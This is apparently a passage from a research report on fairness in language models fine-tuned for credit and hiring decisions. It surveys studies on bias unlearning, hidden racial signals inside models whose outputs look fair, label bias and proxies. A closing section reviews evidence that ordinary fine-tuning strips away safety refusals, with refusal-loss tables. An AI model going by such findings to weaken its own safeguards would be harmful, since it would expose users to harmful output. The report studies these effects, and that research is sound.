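One way to test the hypothesis directly is to reduce a model's bias, fine-tune it as usual, and see whether its decisions become fairer. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on group names such as "Muslim". They then discarded the last layer and fine-tuned the rest on new examples without the penalty. Some of the benefit carried over. On a set of test sentences, their measure of how unevenly false alarms fell on different groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when they left the penalty out of the first stage. Penalising the final model directly worked better, reducing the measure to 4.8.

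Arzaghi and colleagues studied tasks closer to credit and employment, using three general models that had already been through post-training: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion. On questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan, all three gave the stereotypical answer a higher probability than the alternative. The researchers retrained every weight to even out the two probabilities before fine-tuning the models to make predictions about people.

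The balancing method adapts *unlearning*, a technique for making a model lose something it has learned. Training lowers a total made up of four parts:

total = −λ₁ *L*(stereotype) + λ₂ *L*(opposite) + λ₃ *L*(gap) + λ₄ *L*(drift)

The λs are positive numbers that set how much each part counts. *L*(stereotype) is −log of the probability the model gives the stereotypical answer. This term is subtracted from the total, so training lowers the total by making that answer less likely. *L*(opposite) is the same quantity for the other answer, which training makes more likely. *L*(drift) measures how far the model's output on neutral questions has moved from the original, and is included to stop training from damaging the model's other behavior.

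Without *L*(gap), nothing in the training stops it when the two answers become equally likely. The value of −log *p* is 0.69 when the stereotypical answer has a probability of 0.5, 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001, and it keeps rising without limit, so training can always lower the total further by pushing that probability closer to zero. When Arzaghi and colleagues left out the gap term, this happened in the two smaller models. In Gemma, the probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 0.81 to almost zero, which replaced one bias with a more extreme one in the other direction. In Llama, the same training only reduced the gap from 0.560 to 0.390.

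The gap term is the square of the difference between the two probabilities:

*L*(gap) = average of (*p*(stereotypical) − *p*(opposite))²

If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the penalty is 0.25. It falls to zero when both are 0.5 and rises to 1 if training overshoots to 0 and 1. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards equal probabilities, whichever one is higher. The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, a common post-training method that teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. It reduced Llama's gap only to 0.510, which supports their view that ordinary post-training does little to balance associations.

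They then used LoRA to fine-tune the original and the balanced models on three public datasets, with each person's details written out as text. In Adult, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In ACS Employment, it is whether someone has a job, and in German Credit, whether a borrower is a good risk. The table gives results before and after balancing. The lower rows show the demographic parity difference between women and men in the fine-tuned models, in percentage points.

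| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association gap | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.418 → 0.029 |
| Adult | 30.8 → 30.3 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 33.1 |
| ACS Employment | 5.1 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 7.3 |
| German Credit | 5.0 → 11.8 | 10.7 → 7.8 | 13.8 → 7.0 |

There were 27 comparisons, covering three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness (the other two were equalized odds and the gap in accuracy). Balancing improved fairness in 23 of them and did not significantly change accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that associations in a base model can affect the decisions of a fine-tuned one, because the researchers changed only the associations.

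The improvements are mostly small, though. Balancing removed about 90 percent of Llama's association gap but only half a percentage point of a 31-point disparity on Adult. Equalized odds improved somewhat more, such as from 0.315 to 0.280 for Gemma on the same data. Nearly all of the disparity on Adult must come from something other than those associations. An obvious candidate is the data, in which more men than women have high incomes.

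Demographic parity improved in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, the chance of eight or more improvements would be 10 in 512, or about 2 percent, so the result is significant by the paper's statistical test. But the test ignores the size of each change, so an improvement of 0.2 points is treated the same as one of 6.8 points. It also treats the nine results as independent, although they come from only three datasets.

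Of the three datasets, only German Credit is about lending, and it produced both the largest improvements and the worst failure. After balancing, Llama's demographic parity difference rose from 0.050 to 0.118, and its equalized odds difference rose from 0.130 to 0.240. Neither the improvements nor the failure is strong evidence of what balancing does. The dataset has only 1,000 borrowers, about 70 percent of them good risks, and the fine-tuned models were right 64 to 68 percent of the time, which is less often than if they had called everyone a good risk. When a model is this inaccurate, the gap between groups can vary widely for reasons unrelated to stereotypes.

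The modest effect on the larger datasets conflicts less with Steed and colleagues' results than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Arzaghi and colleagues' experiment also probably favoured balancing, because the Adult records state each person's sex in words ("sex is Male"), whereas Steed and colleagues deleted pronouns from the biographies. A model that has learned to treat "women" and "men" more evenly can apply that directly to a record that states the person's sex. If a lender removes that statement and leaves only proxies, balancing may help less. Arzaghi and colleagues' method reduced gender bias on general tests that used names and pronouns absent from its training, but they didn't test loan decisions made from proxies alone.

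Balancing sometimes helped much more when the researchers also added a copy of each fine-tuning record with the person's sex switched, so that the label no longer depended on sex. On ACS Employment with frozen embeddings, the original models had demographic parity differences of 7 to 8 points. Balancing alone reduced these to between 5 and 7 points, and switched copies alone to between 6 and 8. Together they reduced the differences to about 1.5 points. With LoRA fine-tuning, however, the combination did no better than balancing alone on that dataset, and on Adult a gap of about 30 points remained whatever the researchers did.

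*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found weight changes that reduce bias in the pretrained-only versions of Llama and Mistral, then applied the same changes to the instruction-trained versions. These also became less biased, with little loss of language ability. The paper concludes that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be "essentially unbiased". The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because it tested general instruction training, not training on a firm's records. The 30-point gap on Adult is a counterexample, at least if "unbiased" means equal rates of favourable predictions.

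Balancing is still attractive as a partial remedy because a developer can do it once and every firm that adapts the model can benefit. But the developer has to choose which associations to balance, and Arzaghi and colleagues tested only binary gender. A method that needs pairs of opposite answers is harder to apply to age or ethnicity, which have more than two groups, or to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

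### What equal approvals can hide

The bias discussed so far is measured in a model's answers, but a model can also treat two groups equally while its internal calculations still distinguish them. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined this possibility in mortgage decisions. They prompted Gemma-3-12B, a post-trained Google model, and did not fine-tune it for credit.

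The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The model approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 percent of those with White names. It gave different answers in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black one, so a paired-résumé audit adapted to mortgages would have found nothing wrong.

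Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's internal calculations. Gemma processes text in 48 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers representing the application so far. At each layer, they subtracted the list for the White name from the list for the Black name in each pair, then averaged the results over all the pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The model evidently carried information distinguishing the two sets of names through nearly all of its calculations and dropped most of it just before answering.

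A difference inside a model need not have anything to do with its decisions. To find out whether this one could, the researchers added it artificially:

*h*′ = *h* + *αμ*

Here *h* is the list of numbers at a given layer, *μ* is the average difference between the names, and *α* sets the strength of the push. The researchers pushed 32 approved applications with White names toward the Black names. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The opposite push had much less effect on approved applications with Black names, and pushing refused applications in either direction produced hardly any approvals. When they calculated *μ* from pairs of names of the same race, it was smaller and changed fewer decisions, so the effect doesn't come merely from swapping one name for another.

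This shows that the information can change decisions, but the push was very strong. The natural difference was only about 1 percent of the size of the full list of numbers, and the strongest push multiplied it by 40, which no real applicant's name would do. The direction of the effect also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, which also approved the two groups at similar rates, the push worked best on approved applications with Black names. That is hard to explain by a single stereotype that every model absorbs from the web. In Llama 3.1 8B, the push made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions.

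*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that process images. The researchers showed models pictures of workers whose gender was unclear and made the models choose between male and female. The models internally associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, yet some or most of the models answered "male". This mismatch was already present in versions that had only been pretrained, and post-training made it stronger. The researchers conclude that post-training hid the associations without changing them.

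Fine-tuning could make a model's decisions depend again on information that the base model has learned to ignore. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a very small change to Gemma's weights was enough to create a large racial gap in approvals. However, they designed that training to produce a gap, so the result does not show what an ordinary lender's training would do. They did not test whether the model would still treat applicants equally after fine-tuning on real repayment records.

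Frozen embeddings are a more immediate concern because Gemma suppressed most of the difference between names only in its last layer. A lender's classifier trained on embeddings from an earlier layer could use the racial information in them if that helped it match the labels.

Completely removing information about race from the model would be hard with current tools. Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a model's internal state into recognisable features, and found none that corresponded to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their tools were too coarse to isolate it. They also leave open whether removing it would be desirable, since that might make the model worse at legitimate tasks. Until someone finds a safe way to remove it, a lender that fine-tunes such a model has to assume that training can use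 the information, and that the lender's labels will largely determine whether it does.

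## How past decisions become the model's rule

When an employer fine-tunes a model on its old hiring files, the label "invited to interview" means only that a recruiter invited the person. The training loss doesn't measure whether the recruiter was right. Suppose recruiters invited a fraction *q* of the applicants with a certain kind of résumé, and the model gives each of these applicants a probability *p* of being invited. Their average cross-entropy loss (the earlier formula with *q* in place of *y*) has the slope (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], so it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore pushes the model's output towards the rate at which recruiters invited such people, including whatever part of that rate was due to prejudice. Researchers use the term *label bias* when recorded labels are systematically wrong to one group's disadvantage.

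### A model that copies its recruiters

Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, are equally qualified. Past recruiters advanced no unqualified applicants, but they overlooked more of the qualified people in group B than in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified and advanced | 300 | 200 |
| Qualified and rejected | 100 | 200 |

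A model that reproduces every label selects 30 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.67. It rejects twice as many qualified people in group B as in group A. Yet its measured accuracy is 100 percent, because the employer tests it against decisions by the same recruiters.

The model can also be more unfair than the recruiters were. It can reproduce every decision only if the résumés explain every decision, and some probably depended on a recruiter's mood or a busy week. Suppose the model can distinguish applicants only by whether they are qualified and which group they belong to. It learns that the probability of an interview is 0.75 for qualified people in A, 0.50 for qualified people in B and zero for everyone else. The recruiters favoured A some of the time, but ranking applicants by these probabilities puts every qualified person in A ahead of every qualified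 person in B. If the employer fills 500 interview places from the top of the ranking, all 400 qualified people in A get one but only 100 people in B do, and the impact ratio falls to 0.25. With 400 places, nobody from B gets an interview.

All this happens only if the model can tell the groups apart, from a stated trait or a proxy. Otherwise it gives every qualified applicant the same probability, 0.625 (500 / 800), and the ranking favours neither group.

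Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a general version of this condition. They define a model's bias as the average difference between its scores for a male and a female version of the same application. If the error in the labels depends only on sex, adding *b* points for men and subtracting *b* for women, then

bias = bias₀ + 2*b* × Δπ

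Here bias₀ is the bias the model would have if its labels were accurate. Δπ is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man changes when someone switches the application's gender signals. If Δπ is 0, none of the label bias reaches the model, and if it is 1, all of it does.

Isley and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct, then altered them by known amounts to favour men. They trained a regression on frozen embeddings from an OpenAI model to predict the altered scores. Δπ was 0.91, so the regression reproduced nearly all of the added bias. When *b* averaged 2.5 points, the top fifth of applicants by predicted score included almost no women.

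Tests on tables of data show the same dependence on proxies. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained conventional models, not language models, on data they had deliberately mislabelled. When they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the Adult income data as low earners, the gap between the shares of high-earning men and women that the model correctly identified rose from 8 to 21 percentage points. They did the same to ethnic minorities in an employment dataset whose other columns were only weakly related to ethnicity, and the gap stayed at 5 points. Relabelling every employed minority member raised it only to 9. Removing 80 percent of the women from the Adult training data raised the gap there only from 8 to 9 points. An employer that collects more records from an underrepresented group may therefore gain little if the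 labels on those records are biased.

However, a difference in the labels doesn't prove bias. Foreign workers had fewer "good" labels in the data behind CALM, the credit model described earlier, but we can't tell from the records alone whether these workers repaid less often or the lender judged them more harshly.

### Two early cases

The problem is older than language models. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applicants, using admission files from earlier years. The people who had made those earlier decisions were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias. A medical journal wrote at the time that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system.

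The best-known case in hiring is a tool that Amazon developed and later abandoned. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The usual explanation is that Amazon trained it on past hiring decisions that favoured men. Isley and colleagues point out that the same penalty could arise from accurate labels. If something relevant to the job is missing from the data and is more common among men, the model can use signs of gender as a stand-in for it.

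Their own experiment suggests this can happen. With the unaltered admissions scores, the model favoured women over men by 0.64 points, though the estimate is imprecise. The admissions officers apparently had no such preference, because the gap between men's and women's scores was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for 396 relevant details of each application. The embeddings missed some of those details, and the model used gender in their place. An employer with this problem needs better information about its applicants, and correcting old decisions would not help.

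### Borrowers whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender can avoid copying its loan officers' decisions by training the model on repayment, but it only sees whether the people it approved repaid. In LendingClub's public files for 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with a known outcome, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. About 86 percent of the combined total therefore has no repayment label. Researchers call the labels in such data *selective* because an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe.

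The next table shows how selective labels can mislead a lender. Loan officers phoned the employers of applicants who had no credit history, approved the 100 who seemed safest, and kept no record of the calls.

| | Long credit history | No credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Approved | 800 | 100 |
| Approved and defaulted | 40 (5%) | 5 (5%) |

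A model trained on the 900 loans learns to predict a 5 percent risk of default for everyone, with or without a credit history. Testing it on some of those loans would seem to confirm this. But the actual default rate among all 2,000 applicants is 20 percent. If the lender replaces its officers with the model, the lender will approve people without a credit history and lose money on 30 percent of them. It may then stop lending to anyone without a credit history, although 700 of these 1,000 people would repay.

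The problem is milder if the officers used only recorded details, because approved and rejected applicants with identical records then carry the same risk. But the lender still has no repayment data on the kinds of applicants it always rejected. In 2014 LendingClub funded nobody with a credit score below 662, and two thirds of the applicants it declined were below that level. A fine-tuned language model can still score these applicants, but only by extrapolating or by using associations it learned in pretraining.

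*Reject inference* means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test it properly because a lender, Monedo, had approved some loans at random. They used conventional models and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays (0.5 is no better than guessing).

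| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | AUC on randomly approved loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 |
| Estimate labels for a selected few (best method) | 0.817 |

The crude method, which treats every past refusal as correct, did much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants, and the best method did only slightly better than ignoring them. Correcting the evaluation was more useful. In a simulation, testing on past borrowers alone suggested that 1.4 percent of the people the model approved would default, but the true figure was 21 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues' alternative uses an existing score to give each rejected applicant a probability of default, simulates many possible sets of outcomes, and averages the results. On Monedo's data, it reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011.

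Reject inference can't reliably recover what the loan officers knew but didn't record. To correct for this, statisticians look for a *shadow variable*, a detail that predicts repayment but had no separate influence on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) searched for one in the files of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. An earlier analysis co-written by Bücker had used applicants' time at their current address, which had not influenced the bank's decisions but didn't predict repayment either. None of the 13 recorded details met both conditions, and neither did any of the six in 1.8 million LendingClub applications. Bücker argues that this is inevitable, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use any detail that helps.

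A credit model trained only on approved applicants can't by itself show whether a lender was right to reject the others. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes such a model for small Malaysian businesses. Its developers used it to score 264 rejected applicants, found none in the low-risk category, and concluded that the rejections were "not arbitrary". But the model had no information about how any rejected business would have repaid, so the result shows at most that the model and the earlier decisions relied on similar criteria.

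A better check is to lend to a few of the people the model would refuse. In experiments by Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) on three real datasets, approving 2 to 5 percent of rejected applicants was enough to show how severe the problem was, at almost no cost. These extra approvals improved the quality of the rejections, but they looked like a mistake when judged by accuracy alone. An employer could similarly interview a small random sample of the applicants its model turns down.

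### Why deleting names is not enough

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can still use sex or ethnicity when a résumé contains no names or pronouns. The study used 18 general models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, covering 20 occupations, and left out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, another language model wrote one neutral résumé without a name.

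The researchers then added a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of it for men and five for women in each of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian. This produced 40 variants of each résumé, all with the same qualifications, for a total of 4,000. A Malay applicant might play in a kompang (hand drum) ensemble, a Chinese applicant might speak Hokkien, and a man might build computers as a hobby.

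The models identified the applicants' ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and their gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, varying amounts of the added section.

| Details in the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | about 0.97 or higher | 0.47 |
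| Languages and activities | about 0.97 or higher | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97 or higher | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Ethnicity could be inferred from languages alone, while gender became clear gradually from activities, volunteering and hobbies. An employer could remove hobbies without losing much, but would need to keep languages for the many jobs that require them. The 32 volunteers who did the same exercise were about as accurate as the models, so a human recruiter could also have guessed these traits.

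To find out whether the details affected decisions, the researchers first had each model choose between a variant and the neutral résumé. The average gap between the most and least successful groups was 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men did best and Indian applicants worst. In a second test, each model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap was 6.3 points, and Malay women came last. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups in the scoring test, but Indian and Malay women ranked above men of the same ethnicity in the direct comparison. Asking for a short explanation first widened the average gap in both tests to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

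Some of these details might legitimately matter to an employer. A robotics club, for instance, may suggest technical interest. But when the researchers changed only the language, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. They caution that the gaps do not estimate real discrimination, because the résumés were artificial and deliberately included stereotypical details. The models had also never been trained on an employer's decisions. Fine-tuning could strengthen these preferences if the labels are biased, and might weaken them if the labels are fair.

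Even thorough editing can leave traces of an applicant's gender. Isley and colleagues used language models to remove names, pronouns, titles, family terms and gendered organisations from the applications they studied. A simple model predicted applicants' gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent before the editing and 81.3 percent afterwards.

Conventional scorecards also contain proxies for protected traits. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, trained four kinds of mortgage model without race as an input, and the prediction errors still differed between racial groups in all four. They cite work showing that removing a suspect variable may not help, because correlated variables take its place.

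A language model adds knowledge from outside the firm's records. A scorecard has a fixed set of columns, and if only two of an employer's past applicants played the kompang, it has either no column for the instrument or too few examples to learn from. A language model's training data probably included the word in texts about Malay culture. If the employer's labels disadvantage Malay applicants, fine-tuning can train the model to give lower scores to people with Malay-associated details in general, including a kompang player, even if no past applicant mentioned the instrument.

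### Repairing the training data

The most direct remedy is to train on a better label, such as how well people did the job instead of whether a recruiter advanced them. But if an employer hired the 500 people advanced in the first example and all of them did well, every label would be positive, and the model would have no examples of poor performance to learn from. Supervisors' ratings can also be biased. An outcome that looks objective may still be the wrong one to use. Isley and colleagues cite a health care algorithm that used patients' spending as a measure of their medical needs, which disadvantaged Black patients because equally sick White patients spent more.

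**Reweighting** keeps the labels but changes how much each example counts. A common scheme gives each combination of group and label the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In the first example, applicants from B who advanced get a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 / 0.10 = 1.25, and those from A get 0.83. Rejected applicants get 0.94 in B and 1.07 in A. Both groups now have the same weighted share of positive labels. But a qualified person's weighted probability of advancing is 250 / 357, or 0.70, in A and 250 / 437.5, or 0.57, in B. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 13, and the model still ranks every qualified person in A above every qualified person in B. The scheme can't remove the rest of the gap because it gives B's wrongly rejected applicants the same weight as its rightly rejected ones. To do better, the employer would need to know how the bias entered the labels, and Isley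 and colleagues warn that assumptions of this kind may not hold in practice.

**Counterfactual data augmentation** adds copies of the training examples with signals of group membership switched. Arzaghi and colleagues tried it with mixed results. If the copies switch every such signal, qualified people in both groups get a probability of 0.625, and the gap disappears. If they switch only names and pronouns, the gap may remain. Suppose that everyone in B plays netball and nobody in A does. A qualified netball player from B has a 50 percent chance of a positive label, and so does the copy with a name from A, so the model learns to ignore the name and give netball players lower scores.

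Isley and colleagues compared several other remedies on the admissions data. One averaged the scores of the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees that both versions get the same score, but the model selected fewer women and a weaker class than it did with the best method, because averaging removed the original model's slight preference for women, which had been making up for missing information. Another remedy mathematically removed gender from the embeddings, which pushed the model towards selecting men and women at equal rates even if their qualifications differed.

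The best method replaced the embeddings with 396 specific measures, such as past coursework and work experience, which the researchers chose with admissions staff. Language models scored every application on these measures, and the researchers trained a regression on the scores. Gender was hard to predict from the scores (an AUC of 61.7 percent), and the resulting model treated male and female versions of an application almost identically. It selected the strongest and most gender-balanced class at every level of added bias.

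This is promising for hiring, but the test covered only one program, and the added bias depended only on sex, a kind of bias that suits the method. When the researchers simulated a preference for economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men, the quality of the selected class declined as the preference grew. Degree subject was one of the measures, so the model could learn that preference directly.

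### Fine-tuning a model to rewrite job advertisements

A language model can also be fine-tuned to rewrite job descriptions rather than score candidates. In *Foundation Models at Work* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025), researchers from IBM, the recruitment software company Workable and Imperial College London present AutoRefine, which rewrites job descriptions so that a matching engine recommends a more diverse set of candidates to recruiters.

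The researchers began with GPT-2, a small and now very old OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it on job descriptions. They then trained a second component by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. For each rewritten description, their matching engine picked the most similar candidate profiles. The reward was higher when the mix of genders and locations among these candidates was closer to a chosen target. The second component learned to estimate the future reward *V* of each possible next word, and AutoRefine uses the estimate to adjust the first model's probabilities:

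new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β*V*)

β sets the strength of the adjustment. If β*V* is 0.7 for one word and zero for another, the adjustment about doubles the first word's probability relative to the second's. Most of the resulting edits were small, such as changing "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to".

The table gives results before and after rewriting for three sets of candidates. A diversity score closer to zero means the mix is closer to the target.

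| Candidates | Diversity score | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News, a technology forum | −23.5 → −20.2 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Online biographies | −6.1 → −5.9 | 0.70 → 0.55 |
| Workable's platform | −21.0 → −22.7 | 0.62 → 0.67 |

The two measures never improved together. On the biographies, the mix of candidates moved slightly closer to the target while women's impact ratio fell sharply. On Workable's data, the most realistic of the three, women's impact ratio rose, but the increase was not significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.069), and the ratio for candidates from Africa fell from 0.25 to 0.18. The researchers also built their own stand-in for the matching engine, and no real applicants responded to the new descriptions. AutoRefine shows that developers can fine-tune a model directly towards a fairness target, but the results depend heavily on the target they choose.

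## How fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety and fairness training

Fine-tuning can do harm even when every label is accurate. The developer's post-training taught the base model to refuse harmful requests and avoid demeaning answers. When a lender or employer fine-tunes the model, they change the weights that produce this behaviour. Researchers mostly measure a model's safety by its *refusals*, meaning how often it declines harmful requests. They need separate tests to measure whether it treats different groups alike, because refusals and equal treatment can change independently.

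### Why harmless examples can undo earlier training

A model uses the same weights for everything it does, but fine-tuning measures error on only one task. Let *L*(task) be the loss on the lender's examples and *L*(old) the loss on the behaviour the developer taught. The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of *L*(task), which changes the other loss by approximately

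change in *L*(old) ≈ −η ∇*L*(task) · ∇*L*(old)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the task and (−1, 1) for the old behaviour. The product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step makes the old behaviour slightly worse. If the product were positive, the step would improve it. The lender's data contain no examples of the old behaviour, so nothing in training corrects the damage.

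Loan applications and harmful requests share features, so training on the first can change how a model responds to the second. Both arrive as instructions, for instance, and the right response in the lender's data is always to comply. In Salman and colleagues' linear example, by contrast, an old association survived because no training example contained the relevant feature.

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the content of the answers or the process of fine-tuning caused the damage. They kept the questions from the same two collections but replaced the answers with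 ones written by the model itself, Llama 3.2 1B. Fine-tuning on these answers did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original ones, so the new content seems to matter most. A lender's labels are also new content, because the lender wants the model to give answers it would not have given before.

The damage depends on how fine-tuning changes the model's weights, not just on how much it changes them. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual fine-tuning, compared one fine-tuning update with two random changes of the same size. The update raised the measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, while the random changes moved it by 0.3 points up or down. Fine-tuning a model to summarise news also raised the rate by 4.5 points, even though the model got better at summarising. A lender therefore can't assume that a more accurate credit model has kept its earlier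 training.

### How many refusals a model loses

*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four post-trained models on up to five harmless datasets each, making 16 model-dataset combinations. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in each model's average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests.

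| | Rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The loss of refusals depended on both the model and the data. Fine-tuning on the same coding examples left Qwen's refusals almost intact but removed most of Llama 3.2's. An employer therefore can't use the subject of its data, or another firm's experience with a different model, to predict how much its own model will lose.

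Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found much smaller losses in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmless conversations, using four methods that train only a small number of values. After discarding 29 versions that had broken down or could no longer hold a useful conversation, they tested the remaining 235 on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as fraud and privacy violation. The average share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

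The results behind that average differed by method. LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, tended to preserve or improve safety. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning produced the versions that lost the most safety. Unlike ordinary prompting, these two methods train a string of numbers that is placed in front of every input. Both are rare in practice. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of about 50,000 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 96 percent of those models used LoRA.

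The training data may explain why Seth and colleagues found larger losses with LoRA than Taraghi and colleagues did. Chat models wrote the answers in Taraghi and colleagues' conversations, so those answers probably resembled what the four models would have said anyway. The general instructions in the table come from Dolly, a dataset written by people. If unfamiliar answers do the most damage, as Fraser and colleagues' experiment suggests, a column of "approved" and "denied" labels could be riskier than polite conversations.

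Fine-tuning on financial text doesn't always weaken safety training much. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on healthcare, legal and financial data. In the two models that already had safety training, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by only 3.3 percentage points on average. The financial data consisted of questions, answers and news sentences, not loan decisions.

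Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, even report a slight improvement on general safety tests. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to detect conversations that break Chinese financial regulations. Its F1 score for detecting violations in users' questions rose from 16.7 to 90.2 out of 100. Its average score on the general safety tests rose from 79.2 to 81.0 for questions and from 79.6 to 82.4 for answers.

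This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because FinGuard only labels text as safe or unsafe. The general scores show that it can still recognise harmful text, but they don't measure whether it would refuse to write any. Its new task also resembled the tests, unlike predicting loan defaults, so the two gradients probably pointed in similar directions.

### Why safety scores for a screener can mislead

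Small losses of safety are hard to measure reliably. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled from 73 to 82 percent of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. All the versions were substantially less safe than the original, so chance doesn't explain the overall loss. But a firm that tests one version once can't distinguish a loss of two or three percentage points from chance.

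The scoring of a model's answers can also be wrong. Paramkusham first counted refusals with a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The program missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, which inflated one model's apparent rate of harmful answers several-fold. Even sound tests can give different results. In Seth and colleagues' study, the medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5 percent of the requests in one set and 22.1 percent in another.

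Most screeners give very short answers, and training a model to answer this way can also raise the share of its replies to unsafe requests that are judged harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on several tasks, including science questions answered with one letter and reading questions answered with "true" or "false". They gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the replies. After the one-letter training, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen3-4B.

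Many of these replies were just a letter. Answering "C" to a request for help with a crime is useless and doesn't help anyone commit the crime. Llama Guard had wrongly counted a loss of conversational ability as a loss of safety. The results also didn't all go in one direction. Qwen3-4B's rate fell to 5.2 percent after training on the true/false questions.

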